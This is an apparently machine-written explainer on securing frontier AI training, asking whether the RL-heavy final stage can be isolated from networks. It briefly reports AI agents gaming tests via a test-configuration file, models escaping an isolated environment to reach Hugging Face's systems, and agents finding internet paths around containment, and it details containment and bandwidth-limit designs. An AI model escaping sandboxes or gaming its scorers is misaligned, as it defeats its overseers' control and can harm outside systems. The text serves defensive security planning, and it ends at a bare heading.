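# Reinforcement learning at scale and the isolation of final AI training stages

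## Training stages, reinforcement learning and what isolation means

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Its abilities are in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. Developers produce the weights in stages, on large clusters of chips. One proposal for protecting frontier models from theft and sabotage, called final-stage isolation, is to cut off the last part of training from outside networks, along with the checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) it produces, and leave all earlier work connected. The proposal assumes that the last part is small, short and self-contained. Since 2024, the growth of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, has put that assumption in doubt.

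### From pre-training to release

Pre-training is the first and longest-established stage. The model works through a fixed dataset of text and learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. At every position, the training program checks how much probability the model gave to the token that came next and shifts the weights slightly to raise it. This takes an enormous amount of computing but very little else, and all the data can be in place before the run starts. In a report on securing model weights, RAND (2024) put the computing behind OpenAI's GPT-4 at thousands of GPU-years (GPUs are the chips that do most of this work) and repeated a rumour that the model was trained on more than 10 terabytes of data.

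Post-training is everything after pre-training. It usually includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples, such as a question with a good answer or a request with a suitable refusal. The computation is much the same as in pre-training, and the developer again prepares the dataset in advance, but it is far smaller. The other main part, reinforcement learning (RL), works differently and is described separately below.

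The stages do not always follow a simple sequence. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) describes how the Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen-3 model. After an initial "cold start" phase, Alibaba ran an RL stage for reasoning that used fewer than 4,000 question-and-answer pairs, then a second RL stage across more than 20 subject areas.

Release also happens in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (use by the company's own staff) and external deployment. Once customers can use a model, copies of its weights are on machines that answer requests from the internet. RAND's strictest recommendations make an exception for this production use, and RAND called for new hardware to close this gap in security. Isolating training therefore protects a model from theft only until it goes into service. After that, its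 protection depends on how well the developer has secured the serving machines.

### One reinforcement learning step, followed through a coding task

In RL, the model attempts a task, a scorer grades the attempt, and the training program changes the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A rollout is one complete attempt, including all tool calls. Patel and AJ explain that the model may produce anywhere from a few rollouts to hundreds for a single question. Much of the computing in RL therefore goes to running the model rather than updating it.

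Developers split the hardware accordingly. One set of machines, the rollout fleet, runs the model to produce attempts, and a separate set computes the weight updates. The model's environment consists of the task, the scorer, and the files and programs the model works on. Those files and programs mostly sit on ordinary CPU servers. *SAIL* (2026), about a model for scientific tasks, describes the same division into a training engine, a rollout engine and task environments.

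*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how Amazon trains coding agents this way. Suppose the task is to fix a bug in an open-source calendar library that puts dates with two-digit years in the wrong century. The task consists of the bug report, the library's code from before the fix, a set of tests, and a container image (a packaged file system with all the software the task needs). One RL step then runs as follows.

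1. The training program draws the task and asks for a sandbox, a restricted container or virtual machine in which model-written code can run. A CPU server starts the sandbox from the container image. If the server has no copy of the image, data crosses the internal network from an image registry to the server. There was usually an earlier crossing too, from the internet into the developer's network, when somebody built the image out of publicly available software.
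2. A go-between program, the agent worker, sends the bug report to the rollout fleet. The model answers with a command, such as a search for the function that reads years. Text crosses from the worker's machine to the fleet and back.
3. The worker passes the command to the sandbox, which runs it and returns the output, and the model chooses its next command. Text crosses between the GPU machines and the CPU servers on every turn. If the model tries to install a missing package or to look something up online, a request also heads from the sandbox towards the internet. Amazon's default settings for coding tasks block that traffic.
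4. When the model stops, the trainer extracts a patch (the lines that the model changed) and applies it in a second sandbox made from the same image, where the tests run. The patch crosses from one sandbox to the other. Amazon's trainer strips test-configuration files out of the patch, because an earlier agent had used one to bypass the tests.
5. The test result becomes a reward. It crosses to the training machines along with a record of the attempt, and these machines compute new weights.
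6. The training machines send the new weights to the rollout fleet. This is weight synchronisation, and here the whole model crosses a network.

For the update, Amazon uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm with which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model. GRPO judges each attempt against the other attempts at the same task:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

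Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the calendar bug and two pass, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. The update makes the tokens in the passing attempts more probable and those in the failing attempts less probable. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore look for tasks that are hard for the current model but within its range, and the set of suitable tasks changes as the model improves.

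The crossings differ hugely in size. Most of Amazon's runs used a model with 35 billion parameters and 16 GPUs, eight for training and eight for rollouts. At two bytes per parameter, a full copy of the weights is 70 gigabytes, while a bug report or a patch is typically a few kilobytes. The sandboxes never hold the weights. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes a system that takes advantage of this by keeping the sandboxes in a different network domain from the GPUs and giving each task its own small virtual machine. A boundary around the weights therefore does not have to enclose the sandboxes, provided that text can keep flowing between the two sides.

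In practice the steps overlap. Amazon's training machines update the weights from finished groups of attempts while other attempts are still running, and the *InfiX-V1* system can pause an unfinished attempt and resume it after the update. Weight synchronisation recurs throughout the run, so a developer who put the training machines behind a barrier and left the rollout fleet outside would have to send the complete model across it repeatedly.

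### Three reasons to isolate

The usual reason is theft. RAND argues for guarding the weights above all else because using a stolen model costs far less than reproducing one. A rival trying to reproduce a frontier model needs the data, the algorithms and the computing power; RAND cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which is hard to keep secret, and chips to run it on. In 2024 RAND put the cost of running a stolen model at under half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief also escapes any monitoring. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, adds that anyone who has the weights can remove the developer's safety training.

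An attacker might also tamper with the weights themselves, or with the data, code and scoring programs that shape them. In the calendar example, an attacker could corrupt a package inside the container image or change the tests so that bad patches pass. RAND left model integrity outside the scope of its report. Thiergart gives it much more weight. She argues that a state whose own models have caught up has less to gain from stealing a rival's weights and more to gain from sabotaging them, especially once AI systems do much of the research on their successors. She bases this argument on incentives and cites no case of such sabotage.

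The remaining aim is to guard against the model itself by limiting what it can reach during training. Alongside monitoring and alignment, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists security measures that restrict what AI systems can access or affect. An incident in July 2026 gave the company a concrete reason for them. According to Virtualization Review's *OpenAI slows frontier AI training after Hugging Face breach, adds new safeguards* (2026), OpenAI models working on a cybersecurity benchmark got out of an isolated internal environment, found a path to the internet and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

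A single strong barrier would serve all of these aims, but a measure that serves one well can do nothing for another. An outbound bandwidth limit, for example, caps the rate at which data can leave a protected area, so that copying the weights out becomes impractically slow. At one megabit per second, a terabyte of weights would take about three months to leave, but a ten-kilobyte script that attacks somebody else's server would get out in under a tenth of a second. Some of RAND's interviewees thought such caps extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. In another example, Yan and colleagues had blocked outgoing traffic from some of Amazon's sandboxes, which limits what the model can reach, but a live check found that an unrelated program on the same cluster could still run commands inside them. An intruder with that kind of access to a grading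 sandbox could change the reward, and through the reward the weights. Amazon has since added access tokens and rules for incoming traffic.

### Air gaps, filtered connections and one-way imports

An air-gapped system has no connection to outside networks, so people carry data in and out on physical media. An air gap is the strongest of the usual protections against theft, and it also keeps the model from reaching outside systems by ordinary means. RAND's list of ways to steal weights still includes digital access to air-gapped networks and reading signals that leak from equipment. An air gap protects only partly against tampering, because it keeps a remote attacker from logging in and editing the weights, but a poisoned dataset works just as well if it arrives on a disk.

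A filtered connection keeps a network link but has rules that limit what may pass, for instance only requests to an approved list of software sites. This helps with all three aims to the extent that the rules are correct and in force. Yan and colleagues tested six sandboxes labelled as having no outgoing access, and all six reached the internet because the version of the software in use did not install the blocking rules, although another version did. This was a mundane failure, and I suspect a typical one. OpenAI's answer in August 2026 was to layer its controls, so that breaking into one workload or supporting service would not by itself open a way to the internet. Even so, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published that October, reports that the company's own models found new paths to the internet when it set them to attack its containment.

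In a one-way import, the developer copies material from outside, inspects it, and places it behind the boundary, where the model can use it but cannot send anything out. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that OpenAI now does something like this with the web, giving its most advanced models in training a stored version instead of the live internet. A one-way import helps prevent theft and limits the model's reach, but it does little against tampering unless the inspection is good. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for the most sensitive AI systems, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) call for screening all outside data but concede that nobody can yet reliably detect material planted by a sophisticated attacker.

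These arrangements can be combined. An air-gapped training cluster still needs imports, and a cluster with a filtered connection to the company's network may contain sandboxes with no connection at all. Describing a training run as "isolated" is therefore not very informative without specifying which machines are isolated and which traffic is still allowed.

### RAND's five security levels

How strong a boundary must be depends on the attacker. RAND's 2024 report sorts attackers into five classes and defines a security level (SL) against each. The levels are cumulative and cover only theft of the weights.

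- SL1 can likely stop amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers and people who spray untargeted attacks across the internet.
- SL2 can likely stop most opportunistic attacks by professionals, meaning attacks of moderate effort or with no particular target. It does not cover insiders.
- SL3 can likely stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders, including disgruntled employees and industrial spies.
- SL4 can likely stop most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions, of the kind that top states can carry out more than 100 times a year. It calls for hardware limits on how fast data can leave the machines that store the weights.
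- SL5 could plausibly stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states, of which there are only a handful. Outside production use, the weights stay on a completely isolated network.

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. In May 2025, Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on SL5, offered a personal estimate that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. Companies do not publish this information. The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about the lower levels but much less about the upper ones. Some thought SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

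Final-stage isolation is mostly a proposal for the top of this scale. RAND did not think that off-the-shelf tools and standard industry practice could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Against such an attacker, it is hard to avoid disconnecting something, but how much to disconnect is an open question.

### What would make a last stage cheap to isolate

The first factor is size, because every additional machine and engineer inside the boundary adds to the burden of isolation. RAND's SL5 measures include supervised access for everyone who enters, repeated inspection of devices, eight independent layers of security, and a rule that security takes priority over keeping the system running, even when a critical fault needs debugging. If the last stage occupies a small cluster for a short time, a developer can accept slow and awkward working conditions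 there while the rest of the company carries on as before. If it occupies most of the company's chips for most of the year, little of the company's work can carry on as before.

The stage should also need little from outside. Supervised fine-tuning on a finished dataset is close to ideal because it needs only one import, at the start. The calendar task is nearly as good, provided that its container image contains everything it needs. The training system for coding agents described in *LEGO-RL* (2026) packs the software that the tests depend on into the image for this purpose. Such packing can miss things. When Yan and colleagues ran 500 reference patches (fixes already known to be correct), 11 of them got a different verdict with outgoing traffic blocked. That is only about 2 per cent, and a developer can find and repair such tasks before training. Tasks that require web research are a much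 bigger problem, since no one knows in advance which pages the model will need.

Finally, the stage needs a clear start and end. The developer has to choose a checkpoint, move it behind the boundary, and keep every later checkpoint there. All earlier checkpoints stay on connected machines, where a capable thief may be able to steal them. The boundary therefore protects only the difference between the last exposed checkpoint and the finished model. If the final stage adds most of what makes the model valuable or dangerous, that difference is large and the boundary is worth its cost. If the model's abilities build up gradually over a long run, an early boundary means isolating most of the run, which is no longer cheap, while a late one leaves a nearly finished model exposed.

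## The case for isolating only the last stages of training

Final-stage isolation leaves early checkpoints on connected machines, so the case for it depends on the claim that a thief would gain much less from an early checkpoint than from the finished model. The proposal has no standard published statement, so anyone defending it has to piece the argument together, mainly from two sets of security recommendations and a policy essay, all by authors who were arguing for something broader.

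### Why a late boundary looks attractive

A thief who steals the finished checkpoint can use it the same day. A pre-trained checkpoint only continues text, so the thief would have to repeat the post-training to turn it into a capable agent. That requires tasks, environments, scorers, a rollout fleet and people who can keep an RL run stable. It also takes time, during which the developer moves on to its next model. The dangerous skills may also come from the late stages. If a model learns to break into computer systems mainly by practising in RL, losing its pre-trained checkpoint is less dangerous than losing the finished one.

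Starting isolation late also keeps the import simple. Frontier weights take up terabytes, which fit on a handful of drives, so staff can carry the pre-trained checkpoint in once. If the training machines and the rollout fleet are both inside, weight synchronisation never crosses the boundary. Staff can compare checksums (short fingerprints of a file) to confirm that nobody altered the checkpoint on the way. Checksums can't detect tampering during pre-training, though, so isolating only the last stages protects less against sabotage than against theft.

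The main advantage of isolating only the last stages of training is that the strictest rules would apply to one building instead of the whole company. For buildings that hold the most sensitive models, Thiergart and colleagues call for unbroken walls with almost no windows, radio shielding, interlocking double doors at every entrance and at least two cleared people present at all times. They would ban wireless devices throughout the building, and would ban interactive coding and untested or unsigned programs on the machines that hold the weights.

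Some of the cost does not depend on the size of the building. RAND thought that popular machine-learning software would probably fail a strict security review because it depends on so many other packages. A developer would have to secure that software or write a replacement, whether it ran on a hundred chips or a hundred thousand.

### Who comes closest to proposing it

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 report, similarly urges the US government to fund small pilot facilities that can run models but not pre-train them. The pilots would test security technology, train staff and host sensitive government work. They would also serve as "emergency" secure sites for models found after training to be critical to protect. Full-scale secure data centres, costing tens of billions of dollars, would follow.

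This shares the central feature of final-stage isolation, which is a small, well-guarded place for weights late in their development. A site built to run models could also produce rollouts, although updating weights there would be more demanding. But Nevo treats the small site as a step towards guarding everything, and his essay does not discuss RL. An emergency move also does nothing about copies already stolen from the connected machines used for training.

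The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues applies its strictest rules to "covered models", meaning those that pass capability thresholds set by the developer. Developers must train and fine-tune covered models in a "weight enclave", the most protected part of an air-gapped network, but can run lower-risk models outside it. A developer could take this as permission to keep early checkpoints outside the enclave until the model approaches a threshold. The boundary would then depend on the model's capabilities rather than its stage of training, and the developer would have to keep testing checkpoints to know when to move them. The standard's list of assets to protect also includes research and software that could help an adversary develop comparable capabilities, and a checkpoint that needs only a little more training gives the same kind of help.

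### RAND on copies and connections

RAND's recommendations support the reasoning behind final-stage isolation more than the proposal itself. RAND warns that excellent security around one copy of the weights is useless if there is a less secure copy elsewhere. It therefore recommends limiting both the number of copies and the ways the weights can leave, with tighter limits at each higher security level.

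| Level | Copies of the weights | Connections |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | On a limited number of monitored servers, never on laptops | Weights travel only over encrypted, non-public channels |
| SL3 | In a few centrally managed locations; several people, including a senior executive, approve each new full copy | Staff use a vetted interface, a server with capped output or an isolated network |
| SL4 | Only in setups physically separate from the outside world | Hardware caps total output at, for example, 5 per cent of the weights' size a year |
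| SL5 | Only in a completely isolated network or in specialised tamper-resistant devices | At most 50 gigabytes a month may leave the isolated network, apart from weights inside a tamper-resistant device |

A terabyte of weights would take 20 years to leak out under the SL4 cap, but RAND advises against relying on that figure. A thief could steal a copy compressed to four bits per weight and still have a good model, and for some architectures even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. RAND suggests assuming that the useful part is at most a tenth of the file, which would cut the time to two years.

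At SL5, RAND expected the isolated network to contain the whole training environment and some or all of the research environment, which is much more than the last stage of training. The report does exclude models whose weights are not critical to secure, and a defender of final-stage isolation can argue that a pre-trained checkpoint is one of these. But the report also raises the possibility of applying the measures by default to potentially risky models that nobody has assessed yet, and a checkpoint in the middle of training will often fit that description.

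### Why the last stage looked small in 2022

When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the last stage was small. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, a pre-trained model with 175 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on example answers, collected human rankings of its outputs, and then used RL to make highly ranked kinds of output more likely.

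"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" reports computing in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a machine that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Pre-training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. For the largest model in the paper, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 and the RL stage took 60.

60 ÷ 3,640 ≈ 1.6 per cent

The figure is still only about 1.8 per cent with supervised fine-tuning included. A later summary of the paper, also titled *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2023), converts the numbers into time on a single A100, a top GPU of that period. Pre-training would have taken about 32 years and the RL stage 192 days.

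Ouyang and colleagues found that this small stage improved a model's outputs so much that people preferred those of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. A developer could reasonably conclude from this that much of a model's commercial value came from a stage that would fit in a small, closed facility.

The stages were also easy to tell apart. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), which describes a toolkit from the chipmaker NVIDIA for this kind of training, still divides the process into supervised fine-tuning, training a reward model on human preferences, and RL. Most of the difficulty in running the process efficiently came from the RL stage. RL now takes a far larger share of the computing than it did in 2022, so the InstructGPT ratio explains why people found the premise plausible but doesn't apply to current models.

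### What a thief gains from an earlier checkpoint

The InstructGPT figures also expose a problem with the proposal. If the last stage takes less than 2 per cent of the computing, a thief who steals the pre-trained checkpoint has already avoided more than 98 per cent of it. Let P be the computing done before the boundary and L the computing done behind it. The share that the boundary protects is then:

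protected share = L ÷ (P + L)

For InstructGPT, with supervised fine-tuning counted in L, this is 64.9 ÷ 3,704.9, or about 1.75 per cent. If the $78 million RAND cited for training GPT-4 had been split in the same proportions, a thief with the pre-trained checkpoint would have needed only about $1.4 million of computing to finish the training.

If the last stage takes little computing for the developer to isolate, a thief would also need little computing to repeat it. For the proposal to work, something else has to hold the thief back, such as secret methods, scarce data or a shortage of skilled people. That was a fair assumption in 2022, but it is weaker now because so much of the method is public. *NeMo-Aligner* covers every stage from supervised fine-tuning to RL at very large scale. DeepSeek has published the algorithm behind R1, and Amazon's researchers have described their sandboxes,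 rewards and mistakes. A thief would still need good tasks with reliable scorers, but perhaps not many, since Alibaba's reasoning stage for Qwen-3 used fewer than 4,000 question-and-answer pairs.

A laboratory's unpublished methods offer some protection, but final-stage isolation does little to keep them secret. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that methods are harder to guard than weights because they spread through code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Researchers would still develop RL methods in the connected part of the company, where all of these channels stay open. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also report that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That figure is for language models in general, but if post-training improved at the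 same pace, the computing needed to finish a stolen checkpoint would fall to roughly a third within a year.

The extra work matters least to the attackers SL5 is meant to stop. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. A criminal gang might well be unable to do anything useful with a pre-trained frontier model, but a state with its own AI companies could give it to people who train such models for a living.

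A checkpoint from the middle of RL is even more valuable to a thief because it can already follow instructions and use tools. The thief could use it immediately and continue the training later. How close it comes to the finished model depends on when in the run the model improves. If most of the improvement comes early, a checkpoint from the halfway point is nearly as capable, but if the dangerous skills appear only near the end, it may be much less useful.

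According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, so there is no publicly known case of a thief trying to finish training a stolen checkpoint. In one respect, an early checkpoint is more useful to a thief than the finished model, because it may have no safety training to remove.

The value claim still holds mostly as an argument about delay. If a developer is six months ahead and a thief needs four months to repeat the RL, isolating the final stages preserves most of the lead, which may matter a good deal to the company or its government. It does less to address the worry that a dangerous model will get out at all.

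The proposal is more convincing if the early checkpoints are also well protected, which is possible even on connected machines. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that an organisation might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2, depending on how much it thinks each is worth and who might want it. By the same logic, a developer could hold early checkpoints at SL3 and move the late ones to SL5. Criminals and most insiders would then struggle to steal either, and a top-priority state operation could steal only the early ones.

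### A large last stage is still smaller than a laboratory

Defenders of the proposal can accept that RL has grown and still argue that the last stage is the least disruptive to isolate. RAND lists five settings in which a developer has to protect a model: training, research on trained models, internal use, public access over the internet, and installation on a customer's premises. The final stage of one model's training is only part of the first setting. Final training runs also account for only part of developers' research computing, with the rest including small experiments, failed runs and tests of new ideas. All of that other work could stay connected.

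The reply is stronger for people and software than for chips. At SL3, RAND would let at most 50 people work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and some of its experts wanted to limit any access to a number of people in the low tens. A training run can use ten times as many chips without needing ten times as many people. The software can stay small too. Nevo notes that the codebases of leading AI laboratories can reach billions of lines, far more than any team could secure, whereas a site that runs one training system needs only a fraction of that code.

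However, even a last stage that is a small part of what a laboratory runs can be too big for the isolation that Thiergart and colleagues describe, if it needs more chips than one secure building can hold. They require each weight enclave to fit inside a single facility, and they forbid direct network links between enclaves. Anything too large for the outbound bandwidth limit has to travel between enclaves on encrypted drives. For RL spread over several sites, they speculate that staff might carry updates from one site to another once a day.

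## The case that reinforcement learning has removed the small last stage

The main objection to final-stage isolation is that RL has left developers with no small, self-contained stage to isolate. It combines four separate claims:

- RL is now large, in computing, chips and time (the size claim).
- RL spreads the weights over many machines (the spread claim).
- RL environments depend on supplies from outside the company (the supply claim).
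- Developers post-train repeatedly, so no stage is the last (the repetition claim).

These claims have different consequences. Isolating a cluster of 100,000 chips costs more than isolating one of 100, but the larger size doesn't itself break the isolation. An outside connection that training requires does break it, whatever the size of the cluster. The size claim is therefore not enough to show that isolating RL is impossible rather than just expensive.

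### Where the argument comes from

No single author makes all four claims against final-stage isolation. The objection draws on people who were mostly writing about something else.

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* comes closest to stating this case directly. The proposal, from an AI safety research organisation, is to cap the data that leaves a data centre. It suggests training a model in a separate, more tightly restricted data centre and then physically moving the weights to the one that serves customers, but only "if training and inference are very distinct phases". Inference means running the model, which a rollout fleet also does. A separate site could still hold both kinds of work, but it would have to be built for both. Redwood Research does not itself draw this conclusion about RL.

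OpenAI's practices support this case more than its stated reasons do. In August 2026, OpenAI explained that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier RL runs, which it considered the riskiest workloads because they can give a highly capable model access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published that September, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues. Both policies cover whole RL runs and not just a final portion. However, they mainly address what the model might do, so they are weaker evidence about where to put a boundary against thieves.

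Thiergart argues that every addition to a system gives attackers more to attack. She wants developers aiming for SL5 to simplify their systems radically, and lists the design of a much simpler training system as an open problem. She doesn't single out RL, but its rollout fleet, thousands of sandboxes and constant weight synchronisation all add complexity.

### A simple account of the cost

Four kinds of cost are enough to compare the claims:

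cost of isolation = F + hH + M + rT

F is the fixed cost of building the boundary. H is the amount of hardware inside it, and h is the extra cost of protecting each unit. M is the total cost of importing and checking outside material, with a separate charge for each kind of item. T is how long isolation lasts, and r is the weekly cost of slower research.

Facility construction is part of F. A guarded entrance costs about the same whether it protects a hundred chips or a hundred thousand. Thiergart and colleagues concentrate on measures like this because developers have to plan them years ahead. Their task force wants laboratories to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, which is possible only if they have already paid much of F. A developer may therefore have to choose the building's size before it knows how large its RL runs will be.

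The same draft standard requires shielded enclosures for racks in the weight enclave. The enclosures belong to hH, since each additional rack needs one. RL also adds ordinary servers to run sandboxes. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, points out that the number of sandboxes grows with the number of rollouts running at once. Sandboxes hold no weights, so h can be lower for them.

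Web pages illustrate M. Under the draft standard, they would wait in a staging area, physically separate from internal systems, until automated screening cleared them. People would review any pages it flagged. A software package needs different checks from a web page, so a new kind of import can require new tools and new reviewers even if the quantity is small.

OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 gives an idea of rT. After the Hugging Face incident, the company paused RL on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned RL run on hold. It stopped many other workloads until staff could move them to more secure environments. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", although the pause gave it time to extend its monitoring.

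Better tools can reduce r. Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* discusses an interface that lets researchers train a model without handling its weights, and predicts that many would choose it even if they had direct access. If so, some researchers could keep working much as before while the weights stayed behind the boundary. But the interface would cross that boundary, so it would need guarding.

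### Size raises the cost and the value of isolation

If the size claim is true, isolation becomes dearer. More hardware raises hH, and a longer run raises rT. Neither makes the boundary weaker.

Growth in RL also raises the share of the computing that the boundary protects. For InstructGPT, that share was only about 1.75 per cent. According to *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), xAI reportedly used about as much computing for RL as for pre-training when it developed Grok 4. That would make L about equal to P and the protected share about 50 per cent, so a thief who stole the pre-trained checkpoint would still have to do about half of the computing.

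But compute is an imperfect measure of what the boundary protects. Ord notes that Grok 4's performance did not seem to improve much despite the large amount of RL, perhaps because RL is inefficient. A thief might therefore get most of the model's ability by stealing the checkpoint that the developer left outside the boundary.

Whether the last stage is still small depends on what share of a developer's chips one frontier RL run occupies, for how many weeks, and whether those chips fit in a single secure building (see "How much compute, hardware and time reinforcement learning takes"). If a run occupies a few per cent of the chips for a few weeks, the small last stage still exists.

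### Where the copies are matters more than how many there are

The rollout fleet needs the current weights, so RL increases the number of machines that hold them. If all of those machines are inside the boundary, H is larger and insiders have more equipment to tamper with. If some are outside, the boundary is weaker, because a thief can target the least protected copy. Thiergart and colleagues' design requires everything that needs direct access to a covered model's weights, including inference, to be inside a weight enclave.

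A rollout fleet outside the boundary would also undermine final-stage isolation by making the current model easier to steal. Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL is cheaper than you think* describes a system that can upload new weights to shared storage after every training step but greatly reduces traffic by sending only the differences from the previous version. Final-stage isolation leaves the starting checkpoint on connected machines, so a thief who stole that checkpoint and then collected all the differences could reconstruct the current model. An outbound bandwidth limit based on the size of the full weights could therefore be far too high.

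Spreading copies of the weights makes isolation impossible only if training needs machines at several sites and must synchronise them faster than the permitted channels allow. Ord observes that training benefits from having its chips in one data centre, while serving a finished model is easier to distribute. Rollouts are also easier to distribute, so a developer short of space or electricity has some reason to run them elsewhere. The spread claim depends on whether developers do this and how often they send new weights to the other sites (see "How many machines hold the weights during training").

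### An import is not a connection

Of the four claims, the supply claim most threatens isolation, but only in its strongest form, that some tasks need a live exchange with an outside service. An air gap is impossible for those tasks, whatever the size of the cluster, but the developer can still use a filtered connection, which is a weaker boundary. A package that staff can bring in before the run adds to M but doesn't rule out an air gap.

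A developer can depend heavily on outside suppliers without connecting to them during training. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, counted more than 35 companies selling environments to AI laboratories. Some hire programmers to build copies of shopping and delivery websites for agents to practise on. A copy often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. The laboratory buys each copy once and reuses it for later models, so it may be able to spread the work of checking over several training runs, although every supplier is another route for tampering.

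The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues also distinguishes a model's need to reach other systems from a need to reach the internet. Experiments that a covered model writes would run in confined environments outside the weight enclave but still on the air-gapped network. In principle, a coding agent could use its sandbox all day without connecting either one to the internet.

OpenAI now runs all of its frontier RL offline, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026), a Chinese news report. Frontier RL therefore does not always need the live web. This does not show how much work it takes to import web pages or whether the models learn as much from stored copies.

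A developer could settle the question by completing a frontier RL run with every outside connection removed and comparing the resulting model with one trained on the same tasks with live access. The answer could differ between coding tasks and web research (see "Supplying packages and container images to isolated coding environments" and "Replacing live web access and outside services").

### When the last stage keeps moving

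Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of improvement came from post-training and RL alone. This fits the repetition claim but doesn't prove it. Each model may have started again from GPT-4o and had its own last stage, or each may have continued from its predecessor, in which case the "last stage" lasted 18 months.

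Material from one model's late training is also used in earlier stages of another's. Kourabi and Patel describe laboratories saving the logs of RL runs and using them in later training, including mid-training, which falls between the main pre-training run and RL. If mid-training happens on connected machines, the logs have to leave the boundary. Thiergart and colleagues list a model's outputs as an asset that needs protection, because an adversary could use them to train an imitation. The developer can let the logs out, which weakens the boundary, or bring the next model's mid-training inside, which lengthens T.

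Ord discusses a more extreme possibility called iterated distillation and amplification. The developer gives a model extra computing to improve its performance, trains a new model to match that performance without the extra computing, and repeats the process. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved this way. It played 29 million practice games over 40 days, with 25,000 games per round, from which Ord infers about 1,160 rounds. Isolating only the last round would have been almost pointless, because the program from the round before was presumably nearly as good. As of October 2025, Ord had not seen any laboratory use the method successfully on language models.

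If repetition is the normal pattern, a developer can still isolate training, but it can't isolate only the end. T grows until isolation is permanent, and r matters more than the cost of the building. Testing the claim requires knowing which checkpoint each new model starts from and what the developer reuses from earlier runs. The claim fails if developers can name a checkpoint after which the model still gains much of its ability and nothing returns to connected machines (see "Whether there is still a final stage to isolate").

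### Boundaries run around links

The best reply to the size claim is that isolating a cluster depends on the links that leave it, not on the number of chips inside. Suppose a developer expands a cluster from 10,000 chips to 100,000 in the same building. The cables between the chips multiply, but the number that leave the building need not change, so disconnecting the larger cluster could mean unplugging the same few cables.

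Under Redwood Research's proposal for upload limits, staff, electricity and data cables would all enter the data centre at a single point. Optical splitters would copy the outgoing signal to several independent monitoring systems, each simple enough to build from scratch. The outgoing cables would be physically unable to carry the full weights quickly, and some incoming cables might carry data only inward. Little of this equipment depends on how many chips the building holds.

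The proposal to limit uploads was designed for serving customers, which is harder than training because the answers have to leave the building. RL produces huge amounts of text, but almost none of it has to leave if the sandboxes and scorers are inside. Even for serving customers, Redwood Research gave the scheme about a 25 per cent chance of cheaply preventing anyone from stealing the weights without breaching the building's physical security, and about a 60 per cent chance of at least being a useful line of defence. These are rough guesses, as the author disclaimed any expertise in security.

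Some outside connections have nothing to do with RL. Huxiu reports that OpenAI can't disconnect its training facility completely because the facility still needs outside connections for performance measurements, logs and identity checks. In one test, OpenAI gave an AI agent full control of a host machine in a replica of the facility, along with source code and configuration files. The agent used a connection that the firewall allowed to reach a supposedly blocked login interface on the measurement service, then got that interface to fetch outside web addresses. The agent had a lot of help, but the weakness was real, and OpenAI says it has fixed it. A cluster of a few hundred chips would also need logs and logins, so isolating only a small last stage would not have avoided the problem.

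Even if this reply is right, a larger cluster is harder to isolate. More racks mean more shielding, more failed parts and more visits by technicians, and Redwood Research's design relies on searching everyone who leaves. It also assumes the cluster is in one building. If RL outgrows that building, the developer has to send weights between sites, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that even several encryption devices in series could secure a long-distance link against the most capable states.

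## The case for moving all reinforcement learning behind the boundary

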